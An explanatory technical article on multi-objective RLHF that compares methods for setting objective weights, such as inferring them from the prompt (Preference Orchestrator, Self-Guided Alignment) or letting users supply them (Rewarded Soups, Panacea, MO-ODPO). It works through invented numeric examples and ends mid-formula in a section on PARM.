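# Hand-set objective weights in multi-objective RLHF: the burden on users and the cost in training compute

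## How several rewards are combined by weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In its simplest form it has a single target, one score for how good an answer is. Developers usually want several things at once: answers that help the person who asks, that do no harm, perhaps that stay short or raise a laugh. Multi-objective RLHF gives each of these qualities, or objectives, a score of its own, and somebody then has to decide how much each score counts. The usual device is a list of objective weights, non-negative numbers that sum to one, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. (Many papers call them "preference weights" or a "preference vector".)

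In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that users who set weights by hand struggle to tell which ones suit a given prompt, and that a poor choice can lead to a worse answer. They also argue that training spends compute on combinations of weights that are wrong or irrelevant for the prompt. Their introduction presents both problems as reasons to develop a better method, but supports neither with a user study or a measurement of compute, so it is unclear how far either claim holds.

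### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these picks to score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which used comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Developers now run RLHF as one of several training stages, which can include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

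The step from picks to scores rests on an assumption about how people choose, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

When two answers have the same score, people are equally likely to pick either. A gap of 1 means that they pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that no unique reward function does this. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt would fit the data equally well.

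The reinforcement-learning stage then looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes to them. π₀ is the reference model, a copy of the language model from before this stage, and the KL divergence measures how far π's answer probabilities have drifted from it. The number β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. Without the penalty, training tends to optimise too hard against the reward model, which only approximates human judgement, and Lambert describes how this goes wrong. Zeng and colleagues give the problem's exact solution in theory, in which the best model multiplies each answer's probability under π₀ by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

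### The weighted sum

For several objectives, developers collect separate judgements on each. BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions, has one set of labels for which answer is more helpful and another for which is less harmful. Each set trains its own reward model, and for n objectives the scores go into a weighted sum:

r_w(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + wₙrₙ(x, y), with every wₖ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

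Combining several rewards into one in this way is called linear scalarization. The set of all permissible weight vectors w is the weight simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. At each corner, one objective has all the weight.

MORLHF, the basic form of multi-objective RLHF, puts r_w where r stood and leaves the rest of the machinery alone. For a fixed w it maximises

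E[r_w(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Each training run produces a model for one choice of w. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how developers serve people with other priorities by training a separate model for each of a range of weights. In steps of 0.1, this takes 11 runs for two objectives and 66 for three. The paper's own method, MODPO, trains directly on comparisons instead of using reinforcement learning, but it still requires choosing w before each run.

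*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) mentions two advantages of combining scores with a plain weighted sum: the algorithms are simple, and a person can read the weights as relative importance. It also notes that a weighted sum cannot enforce a strict ranking of objectives, such as "harmlessness first, and helpfulness only among the harmless answers".

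The following example uses invented scores to show how the weighted sum works. Suppose the first prompt is about how to treat a mild sunburn, the second is about how to open a locked front door without the key, and the language model can give only two answers to each.

| Prompt (invented) | Answer | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sunburn | A: clear, sound advice | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1. Sunburn | B: vague advice | 0.3 | 0.8 |
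| 2. Locked door | C: full lock-picking instructions | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 2. Locked door | D: "call a locksmith" | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on harmlessness. On the sunburn prompt, A leads B by 0.6w + 0.1(1 − w), which is positive for every w from 0 to 1. On the locked-door prompt, C leads D by 0.5w − 0.7(1 − w) = 1.2w − 0.7, which is zero at w = 7/12, about 0.58. The locksmith answer (D) scores higher below that weight, and the instructions (C) score higher above it.

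The crossing point of 0.58 depends on the units of the two scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total, but a unit of helpfulness and a unit of harmlessness need not be worth the same to anyone. Doubling all the harmlessness scores in the table moves the crossing point to about 0.74, even though the answers stay the same. The effect of choosing "equal weights" therefore depends on how the developers scaled their reward models, which most users have no way of knowing.

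### What the weights can reach

Some comparisons need no weights. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one, as A dominates B. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates. From any option on the front, one objective can improve only if another gets worse. C and D are both on the front for the locked-door prompt. In research papers, the options are usually whole models and the scores are averages over many prompts, but the definition is the same.

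Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that if every weight is positive, whatever maximises the weighted sum lies on the Pareto front. If some weight is zero, it may be possible to improve the maximiser on that objective without making it worse on any other.

Some answers on the front, however, never get the highest weighted score, whatever the value of w. A third invented answer to the locked-door prompt, E, explains in general terms how locks work and scores (0.6, 0.5). Neither C nor D dominates E, so it belongs to the front. But even at w = 7/12, where E comes closest to winning, it scores 0.56 while C and D each score 0.61. E lies in a dent in the front, and *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) treats the fact that weighted sums cannot reach such dents as a fundamental limitation of fixed weights.

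How much this matters for language models is less clear, because they sample their answers from a distribution. A model that gives C 40% of the time and D 60% of the time averages (0.6, 0.62), which beats E, so skipping E loses nothing on average. But each user gets a single answer, and may well prefer a reliable compromise to a random choice between extremes. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* makes a similar point about medicine, where patients would probably object to a random choice of drug.

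### Who picks the weights, and when

A developer may pick the weights before training, as in MORLHF. The weights are then part of the reward used to train the model, so changing them requires another training run. In *Preference Orchestrator*, the MORLHF baseline for general chat gives every objective the same weight on every prompt. Older fields set weights in much the same way, but with more expertise. In wind-farm control, for example, engineers often use operators' experience to set the trade-off between power output and turbine wear.

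A model that has to work for many different weight vectors w needs to be trained on many of them, so the training algorithm may repeatedly sample w from a weight distribution. The common choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which is defined over the simplex. Its symmetric form has one parameter, α. Most samples fall near the corners of the simplex when α is below 1, spread evenly when α equals 1, and gather around the centre when α is above 1. Someone still has to choose α or a rule for adjusting it, even though the individual weights are no longer set by hand.

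A user can also state the weights with each request to a weight-conditioned model, which adjusts its answer to match them. Lee and colleagues put the weights into the prompt as text, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful".

Liu and colleagues complain that hand-set weights burden users, and earlier work raised a related concern. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two situations in which the weights are missing when training begins, using the example of a public transport system that trades travel time against pollution. If pollution has a market price that changes daily, the right weight exists and planners only have to wait for it. If a faster train line would spoil a beautiful view, there may be no right weight to find. Asking for weights then forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which Roijers and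 colleagues consider much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They would rather show people the alternatives and let them pick. The distinction matters for chatbots because a user may have a definite trade-off in mind but not have typed it yet, or may be able to recognise the better answer on sight but not give a percentage.

### Two kinds of irrelevant combination

The complaint about compute needs a closer look at the word "irrelevant", because it covers two quite different things.

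On the sunburn prompt, both objectives favor A, so the weights never make B the better answer. A scores higher at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and training at all three is mostly redundant. Because of the drift penalty, the weights still affect how strongly the model prefers A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the exact solution gives A a probability of 73% when all the weight is on harmlessness and 99.8% when all of it is on helpfulness.

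Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, counted how often the labels for different objectives disagree about which of two answers is better. In BeaverTails, with two objectives, they disagreed on 53.83% of pairs. In HelpSteer, a dataset aimed at making answers more helpful, they disagreed on 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five. The labels agree on the remaining pairs, close to half of BeaverTails and more than four-fifths of HelpSteer, so no choice of weights would reverse their order. The count covers answers already in the datasets, and a model in training writes new ones, so these shares are only a rough guide to what happens during a run.

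Li and colleagues also trained models on equal-sized subsets of data with 0%, 30%, 60% and 90% conflicting pairs. With fewer conflicts, the models generally scored better but covered a narrower range of trade-offs as the weights varied. The range may have narrowed because agreeing pairs teach a model little about how to respond to the weights, though Li and colleagues suspect that filtering out conflicts made the data less varied.

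In the other kind of irrelevance, the weights change the answer to one that nobody would want for that prompt. If a request for bomb-making instructions replaces the locked-door prompt, and C and D keep their scores, an algorithm that draws w evenly from the segment will land above 7/12 in five draws out of twelve and reward the model each time for giving the instructions. Lee and colleagues illustrate their prompt format with a question about making a bomb, at 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Their algorithm draws weights without regard to the prompt, so the same question could come up in training at 20% harmless and 80% helpful. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* raised an early version of this worry, warning that computing a whole front can take a lot of effort on solutions of very low value to the user.

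The two kinds call for different evidence. Given the candidate answers, anyone can identify the sunburn kind from the scores by checking whether the ranking ever flips as the weight changes. No one can identify the bomb kind from the scores alone, because the locked door and the bomb have the same four numbers. On the locked-door prompt, weights on both sides of 0.58 are useful, since someone locked out of their own house has good reason to want C and a landlord publishing advice for tenants might prefer D. Calling a weight wrong for a prompt therefore requires a judgement from outside the reward models about what people should get there.

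Researchers have proposed three ways to set the weights. Liu and colleagues use a small network, called a weight adapter, to infer them from the prompt. Lee and colleagues let the user choose them and train one model to work with whatever weights the user states. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* has the optimiser adjust them during training.

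## The case for inferring weights from the prompt

Liu and colleagues illustrate the burden on users with a sensitive political question, where the frankest answer may cause offence and the safest may leave out what the person wanted to know. They argue that ordinary users struggle to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness in such a case, and that a model should infer the balance from the prompt.

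Users who set weights by hand also have to reconsider them for every prompt. The answers about the locked door and the bomb have the same scores, so no fixed weight gives people help with the door and a refusal on the bomb. A user would have to notice this and change the weights between prompts.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Guided Alignment* that users may know roughly what kind of answer they want but lack the intuition to turn this into the exact weights a model needs. The paper calls the mental effort prohibitive but does not test this on users.

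### Numbers that change meaning

Wang and colleagues also object that models taking scores as part of the prompt are trained on measured scores but run on scores that users make up. During training, a reward model or a human annotator scores an existing answer y to a prompt x, and the language model learns P(y | x, s), the probability of that answer given the prompt and its scores s. Once the model is in service, a user types in the scores instead, for example 0.8 for helpful and 0.2 for harmless.

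The number a user types may not mean the same thing as the number used in training. In training, 0.8 describes an answer that scored 0.8 on helpfulness, but a user who types 0.8 may only mean that helpfulness matters a good deal to them. Users may also type a combination of scores that no training example had. If someone asks about bombs and requests full marks on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the training data probably has no answer to such a question that earned both.

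The complaint applies more to some models that accept numbers than to others. Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt and use the same weights to compute the reward, so 0.8 means the same thing in both. The mismatch is greater in Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM, two earlier methods that put reward values in the prompt and train the model to imitate answers with those values.

### Weights drawn without regard to the prompt

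The complaint about training concerns weight-conditioned models, which need sample weights to train on. Lee and colleagues describe two earlier methods, neither of which uses the prompt to choose these weights. Panacea samples the weight simplex evenly, with extra emphasis on the corners. MO-ODPO samples from a Dirichlet distribution and sets the distribution's parameter by grid search, which means trying a set of values.

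Liu and colleagues object that weights drawn at random may lie far from those that suit the prompt. This problem grows with the number of objectives. Suppose the right weights for a prompt are equal and the algorithm samples weights uniformly from the simplex. The chance that a draw comes within 0.1 of the right weight on every objective is 20% for two objectives, 6% for three and about 3% for four. If each prompt has one right set of weights, most of the training on this prompt uses weights that don't suit it.

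Much of the argument depends on that "if." A developer who wants a model to obey any weights a user might state has a reason to train on weights far from the supposedly right ones. Lee and colleagues also object to drawing weights from a distribution fixed in advance, but for the different reason that it doesn't account for which weights the current model handles badly.

### What a recorded choice reveals

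Developers need examples of the right weights to train a network that predicts them, but nobody has a dataset of those. Developers do have many records of which answers people preferred. The case for inferring weights depends on these preferences revealing the right balance for each prompt. If people chose a cautious answer for one question and a detailed answer for another, caution presumably mattered more for the first and detail for the second.

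On this premise, a network that reads the prompts can learn to treat the locked-door prompt and the bomb prompt differently, even though the scores alone cannot distinguish them. It learns the difference from annotators who pick the instructions for the door and the refusal for the bomb.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had already built a reward model along these lines in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They considered fixed weights too rigid. They wanted safety to have a large weight on prompts that could easily trigger an unsafe answer, and the objectives related to helpfulness to dominate on maths problems. Their model, ArmoRM, scores each answer on 19 objectives. A small network called a gating layer reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. The final score is the weighted sum of the 19 objective scores.

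The gating layer learns from pairs of answers in which one is the preferred answer. With R for the weighted sum, the loss on each pair is

−log σ(b · (R(preferred) − R(rejected))),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a learned scale b. The 19 individual scores stay fixed during this stage, so training can improve the ranking only by changing the weights. If people prefer the lock-picking instructions, the loss pushes the weight on helpfulness up, past the crossing point of 0.58 and further. If they prefer the refusal on the bomb prompt, it pushes the weight down. Nobody has to say what the correct weight is, because the loss only asks for the preferred answer to come out ahead.

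Most of ArmoRM's objectives gave higher scores to longer answers, and non-negative weights cannot cancel a bias that the objectives share. Before weighting, ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, chosen so that the adjusted score no longer correlates with verbosity on a reference dataset.

### How Preference Orchestrator obtains its weights

Liu and colleagues use the premise more directly. ArmoRM compares two answers, but they compute target weights from the scores of the preferred answer alone, in four steps.

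1. Take a prompt x and its preferred answer, and score the answer with all K reward models. This gives K numbers, r₁ to r_K.
2. Turn the scores into target weights with a softmax, a function that makes any list of numbers positive and scales them to sum to one. The target for objective k is qₖ = e^(rₖ/τ) / (e^(r₁/τ) + … + e^(r_K/τ)), where the temperature τ is 0.1.
3. Train the weight adapter to predict these targets from the prompt alone. The loss is the KL divergence between the targets and the adapter's output, which is zero when they match.
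4. Use the adapter's output wherever training would otherwise need hand-set or random weights.

The temperature controls how strongly the targets favour the highest-scoring objective. At 0.1, an objective that scores 0.1 above another gets about 2.7 times its weight, and one that scores 0.5 above gets about 148 times. The earlier invented answers show this effect, assuming people prefer the instructions for the door and the refusal for the bomb.

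| Prompt | Preferred answer | Helpful, harmless scores | Target weights, τ = 0.1 | Target weights, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburn | Clear, sound advice | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| Locked door | Full instructions | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.999, 0.001 | 0.668, 0.332 |
| Bomb | Refusal | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.007, 0.993 | 0.378, 0.622 |

At either temperature, the weight on helpfulness is above 0.58 for the door and below 0.58 for the bomb, so the answer people preferred gets the higher weighted sum. This example is favourable because each preferred answer is clearly strongest on the objective that decided the choice. It is harder to judge whether softmax targets are sound for real answers.

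The adapter takes only the prompt as input, so it can produce weights for a new question before anyone has answered it. But if two people send the same prompt and prefer different answers, the adapter can give them only one set of weights, and the KL loss pulls those weights towards some average of their targets.

Liu and colleagues build the adapter on xlm-roberta-base, a small pretrained network for text in many languages. They train it in batches of 32 with a learning rate of 0.00001.

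### Two uses for the adapter

In MORLHF, the adapter's output for each prompt replaces the fixed weights in the reward, and the rest of the training objective stays the same. Fixed weights are the special case in which the adapter gives the same output for every prompt. In principle, a developer therefore loses nothing by letting the weights vary, provided the adapter predicts them well.

For general chat, Liu and colleagues apply this to Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They use four reward models, which score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A single training run produces one model that people can use without supplying any weights, because it has already learned to favour different objectives on different prompts.

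The adapter can also guide the training of a weight-conditioned model. Liu and colleagues follow the two stages of Rewards-in-Context. The offline stage fine-tunes the language model on existing answers for 10,000 steps. In the online stage, the model writes new answers to sampled prompts and trains on them for 5,000 steps over two epochs, or rounds, with 5,000 sampled prompts in each. The original method draws preferences at random during the online stage, but Liu and colleagues use the adapter's predictions instead. They tried this version on summaries of Reddit posts and on conversations with an assistant, both with LLaMA-7B as the language model.

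This second use addresses both the compute needed for training and the burden on users. During training, the adapter directs learning towards the weights it predicts for the prompt. Afterwards, it can supply the weights that a user would otherwise have to enter.

### Self-Guided Alignment: predicting scores

In Self-Guided Alignment, Wang and colleagues have the language model make the prediction itself, without a separate adapter. They argue that a prompt often shows what its writer cares about, and suggest that the clues lie in its background, its content and the outcome the writer expects. For example, someone who is going on holiday to a ski resort and asks what to expect needs a correct and helpful answer, while someone who asks for a joke about people resigning from their jobs has little use for factual accuracy.

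In Self-Guided Alignment, the model predicts a score for each objective rather than a weight. Weights sum to one, so raising one lowers the others, while scores can all be high or all be low. Preference Orchestrator would derive the same equal target weights from an answer that scores 0.9 on both objectives and one that scores 0.2 on both. Self-Guided Alignment distinguishes these answers because its scores describe how good an answer should be as well as which qualities it should favour.

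For each training prompt, the target scores are those of the chosen answer, which Wang and colleagues define as the one with the highest average score across all objectives. A reward model supplies the scores for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, while UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 already include scores. Averaging weights the objectives equally for every prompt, so a fixed weighting still determines which answer the model learns from, although no user has to enter it.

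### One backbone, two heads

The formal starting point is the joint probability of an answer y and its scores s, given the prompt x. By the chain rule of probability, it splits into two parts:

P(y, s | x) = P(y | x, s) · P(s | x).

A shared network, the backbone, processes the text and feeds two output modules, or heads. The regression head, which corresponds to P(s | x), estimates the scores from the prompt. It is a small network that takes the backbone's internal state at the prompt's last token (a token is a word or part of a word). The language head, which corresponds to P(y | x, s), generates the answer token by token from the prompt and the scores. It receives the scores as ordinary text, in a sentence that begins "Your response must satisfy the following scores".

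Both heads train together on the loss

L = L_CE + λ · ‖s − μ(x)‖².

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the usual loss for training a language model to imitate text. It is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the chosen answer. The second term is the squared distance between the true scores s and the regression head's prediction μ(x), weighted by λ.

The squared distance follows from treating the scores as normally distributed around the prediction, with the same variance σ² for every objective. (This σ is a standard deviation, not the function in the Bradley–Terry formula.) The negative logarithm of that distribution is ‖s − μ(x)‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so λ equals 1/(2σ²). Wang and colleagues set λ to 1,000, so an error of 0.1 on one objective adds 10 to the loss.

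They justify the large λ in two ways. The first is probabilistic and assumes that true scores differ from the prediction by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is hard to take literally for HelpSteer2, whose scores move in steps of 0.25. The second is practical. An answer has hundreds of tokens that contribute to the language loss, but the regression head makes only one prediction per prompt, so with a small λ its signal might have little effect on the shared backbone.

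When the trained model receives a question, the regression head predicts the scores. The program writes them into the prompt, and the language head produces an answer that matches them. The prediction takes little extra computation because the regression head reuses a state that the backbone computes anyway.

This design reduces the mismatch between training and use but does not fully remove it. The language head trains on measured scores but later receives predicted ones, so any error by the regression head carries over into the language head's input. The predicted scores also differ systematically from the measured ones. When similar prompts have chosen answers with different scores, the squared loss favours a prediction near the average of those scores, which may not match any of the answers.

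### Learning from pairs

The loss above uses only the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues also offer a version based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also uses the rejected answer. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage.

Direct Preference Optimization rearranges the exact solution to the RLHF objective to express an answer's reward as β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can compute from the language model's own probabilities.

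Self-Guided Alignment adds the scores s to the condition. For a chosen answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log[π(y₊ | x, s) / π₀(y₊ | x, s)] − β log[π(y₋ | x, s) / π₀(y₋ | x, s)]).

σ is again the Bradley–Terry function, and β is 0.1. The loss falls when the model raises the chosen answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. Both answers appear with the chosen answer's scores. L_DPO replaces L_CE in the total, and the regression term stays the same because it depends only on the prompt and the chosen answer's scores.

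### Objectives that should not be for sale

Other work also supports the premise, shared by these two systems, that context decides which objectives matter, but the premise does not always lead to the use of weights. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that AI systems often fail in open-ended tasks because they pursue the wrong objective for the situation, even when they could do better. The same question may be a harmless request for information in one setting and raise a privacy problem in another.

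They accept a single combined score only if the objectives are measurable, comparable on a common scale, stable across contexts and legitimate to trade against one another. A weight adapter relaxes the stability condition, because the weights can change with the prompt, but it still requires the other three.

The condition about legitimate trades is the most problematic. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one objective can offset a loss on any other. Zhou and colleagues object that helpfulness does not excuse a breach of privacy, nor comfort a falsehood. They would treat some objectives as constraints in the contexts where they apply, and allow trade-offs only among softer objectives such as style and efficiency.

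A weight adapter can imitate a constraint by giving one objective nearly all the weight, as in the target for the bomb prompt. The protection then depends on the adapter detecting every dangerous prompt and predicting a similarly extreme weight each time. A rule that removes forbidden answers before any weighing would still depend on detecting the danger, but a very high helpfulness score could not override it.

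Zhou and colleagues also want systems to consider asking for clarification, admitting uncertainty or passing the matter to a human. These options matter when a prompt leaves out the decisive facts. For example, someone who asks how to open a lock may not say whether they own the door. A person might ask about that first, but an adapter still has to produce weights for the prompt.

### Users who do have weights in mind

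Both teams leave users a way to choose the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues' weight-conditioned model still accepts weights with a request, and they tested it on summaries and assistant conversations with a range of user preferences. Only their MORLHF version lacks this option, because its trained model takes no weights as input.

Wang and colleagues also let a user replace the predicted scores. They warn that training the two heads together may disturb the model's trade-offs when a user does this. They present their method as a separate direction, not a replacement for methods that try to cover the Pareto front.

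In both systems, the inferred weights can therefore serve as a default that most people never change. The default works less well for users who override it with unusual weights, because adapter-guided training focuses on weights near the adapter's predictions and possibly covers the ones these users want less.

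## The case for user-set weights and one model trained for all of them

Suppose two people send the locked-door prompt in the same words. One is standing outside her own house and wants the instructions. The other is a landlord writing advice for tenants and wants the locksmith answer. An adapter that reads only the prompt has to give both of them the same weights, so one of them gets the wrong answer whatever weights it predicts. The target weight on helpfulness would be 0.999 for the homeowner and 0.007 for the landlord. If half the training examples came from each kind of person, the average would be about 0.50, which is below the crossing point of 0.58, so at that weight everyone would get the locksmith answer.

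A larger adapter would not fix this, because the deciding fact is not in the prompt. The opposing view is that users should set the weights, and that the model should answer well at any weights they choose.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rewarded soups* that no single model can match everyone's preferences, because people disagree about aesthetics, politics and fairness and expect different things from a machine. Training towards a consensus still favours some principles over others, which can misrepresent marginalised groups. They also object to engineers settling the trade-off before training, because this shifts responsibility to the engineers and makes the choice less transparent. Users could make a better-informed decision by choosing among trained alternatives.

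One person's priorities also change. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that people may want empathy in one situation and efficiency in another. They use "alignment" to mean training towards one fixed preference, typically an average that the developer chose. They want "controllability" instead, meaning that the model's answers change systematically when the user changes the weights.

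Preference Orchestrator learns from answers that annotators preferred, so the weights it infers reflect the annotators' priorities. Users who share those priorities save some effort, but others need a way to override the weights.

All of this assumes that users have a trade-off in mind and can put it into numbers. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, state that they take the weights as given and study only how to use them in training.

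### Averaging the parameters of single-objective models

Serving any weights by brute force would take one training run per setting. Rame and colleagues note that a small change in preferences can call for a very different model, so the grid of settings has to be fine. Their alternative, Rewarded Soups, needs only one run per objective. Each run starts from the same pretrained model and produces an expert in one objective. If θₖ stands for all the parameters of the expert in objective k, the model for weights w is

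θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ.

Rame and colleagues' working hypothesis is that blending experts fine-tuned from a shared start produces a model that scores at least as well on every objective as the weighted average of the experts' scores. This is not obvious, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. The same averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, but a shared start keeps the parameters close together during fine-tuning. Rame and colleagues prove that the hypothesis approximately holds in a simplified setting and check it in experiments.

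With LLaMA-7B, they compared the blends with models trained separately on weighted sums. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for the blends and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the blends and 1.186 for the separately trained models. Two training runs therefore gave results close to those of a whole series of runs.

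The user supplies the mixing coefficients, and the best coefficients may differ from the user's objective weights. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its helpfulness is −(θ − 1)², and its harmlessness is −4(θ + 1)². The helpfulness expert is at θ = 1 and the harmlessness expert is at θ = −1, so an equal blend gives θ = 0, while the best model for equal objective weights is at θ = −0.6. The equal blend is still on the Pareto front, but it is the best model for a user who puts 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. Rame and colleagues allow for this by letting the user try many sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set whose answers score best by the user's own standard, which requires the user to supply a way of scoring answers. They found that using the objective weights directly as coefficients could also work in practice.

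Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that if every request comes with its own objective weights, the system has to blend models again for each request, although a finished blend runs as fast as any other model. Lee and colleagues object that training never improves the intermediate models directly, because a combination rule produces them.

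### Building the weights into the network

Other methods train the intermediate settings too. Many of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters. For each large matrix W₀, LoRA trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, and adds their product BA to W₀.

Panacea puts a diagonal matrix between the two:

W = W₀ + B · diag(s₁, …, sᵣ, γw₁, …, γwₙ) · A.

W and W₀ are matrices of network parameters, and w₁ to wₙ are the objective weights. Training fits the strengths s₁ to sᵣ, which are the same for every user, and the scale γ. Each objective also has one direction of its own, with a strength proportional to that objective's weight. Each training step draws weights, uses them to set the strengths of the objectives' directions, and optimises for the same weights. After training, the user supplies only the weights.

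*Panacea* (2024) reports tests with up to ten objectives and no sign that performance levelled off. For ten objectives, a grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 92,378 points, so training a model for each would be infeasible.

Conditional Language Policy also takes weights from the user. It keeps some separate parameters for each objective and blends them as Rewarded Soups does, but trains them together. At each training step it draws weights, blends the parameters accordingly and optimises the result for those weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the method inserts the weights into the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The objectives can share the remaining parameters, which keeps the model small. Gupta and colleagues point out that the method still has to combine parameters for each request.

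Karouzos and Aletras take a similar approach in LambdaMix. They give each objective its own LoRA module and add the modules together in the proportions the user requests. During training, one set of weights determines both the mixture of modules that generates the answers and how much each reward counts. Training starts from equal weights and gradually widens the range, so the modules learn to work together before they are trained on one-sided weights.

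### Writing the weights into the prompt

A language model already reads instructions, so the simplest way to tell it the weights is to write them down.

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead scores existing answers with every reward model and adds the scores, rounded to one decimal place, to the prompts. The language model then learns to imitate each answer given its prompt and scores. Poor answers stay in the data because they show the model what a low-scoring answer looks like.

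Few existing answers score well on every objective, so Yang and colleagues add an online stage. They ask the trained model for answers with the top score on all objectives but one, and a random score on the remaining one. They discard new answers that miss the threshold on every objective and train on the rest.

The user supplies weights, and a formula converts them into target scores. With n objectives, any objective with a weight of at least 1/n gets the highest score in the training data as its target. An objective with a smaller weight w gets a target n·w of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness therefore set the helpfulness target at the highest score and the harmlessness target 40% of the way up. This partly answers the objection in *Self-Guided Alignment* that users make up scores, but equal weights still set both targets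 at the highest score, and reaching both may be impossible.

MO-ODPO, the method of Gupta and colleagues, puts the weights in the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". The model generates two answers, and the reward models, which are not given the weights, score both. A DPO step then treats the answer with the higher weighted sum of scores as the preferred one.

If the model writes C and D for the locked-door prompt, C wins at a helpfulness weight of 0.8 and D wins at 0.2, so the model learns to respond to the weight. If it writes A and B for the sunburn prompt, A wins at any weights, so the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. Lee and colleagues add that DPO uses only the order of the two answers, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one.

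Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with two small PaLM 2 models on assistant conversations and Reddit summaries. Its Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a prompt-based method that used ordinary reinforcement learning. It did not dominate a blend of DPO-trained experts, which reached the highest score on each objective but offered worse trade-offs between objectives. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

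He and colleagues try to enforce the weights more strictly. They begin with a small game in which a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on plain weighted sums did not follow the requested balance, because one activity dominated. Their language-model method, MOC, puts the weights in front of the question and adds a penalty to the training objective:

c₁ · (weighted objective) − c₂ · max(0, MSE(average scores, w) − φ).

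MSE is the mean squared difference between the model's average scores and the weights, and φ is the tolerated difference. The algorithm recomputes c₁ and c₂ during training to find a step that improves both terms.

The user still supplies weights, but MOC partly treats them as target scores. Taken literally, these targets can make the model worse without benefiting anyone. If a user asks for 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, and the model averages 0.9 on both, the penalty pushes harmlessness down towards 0.2.

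Models that read weights from the prompt may also respond to them only weakly. Karouzos and Aletras varied the weight across its full range in steps of 0.1 and recorded how much the average scores changed. On Qwen3.5-9B, helpfulness changed by 1.931 points and harmlessness by 1.982 with LambdaMix, but by only 0.300 and 0.379 with the prompt-based variant of Conditional Language Policy. They suggest that mixing modules changes the network directly, whereas a model that reads weights has to learn what the text should change.

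### Steering a model without retraining it

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, leave the language model frozen. A separate reward model takes the user's weights and rates each possible next token as the answer unfolds. The combined probability of a token is proportional to

π_base(token) · π_w(token)^(1/β),

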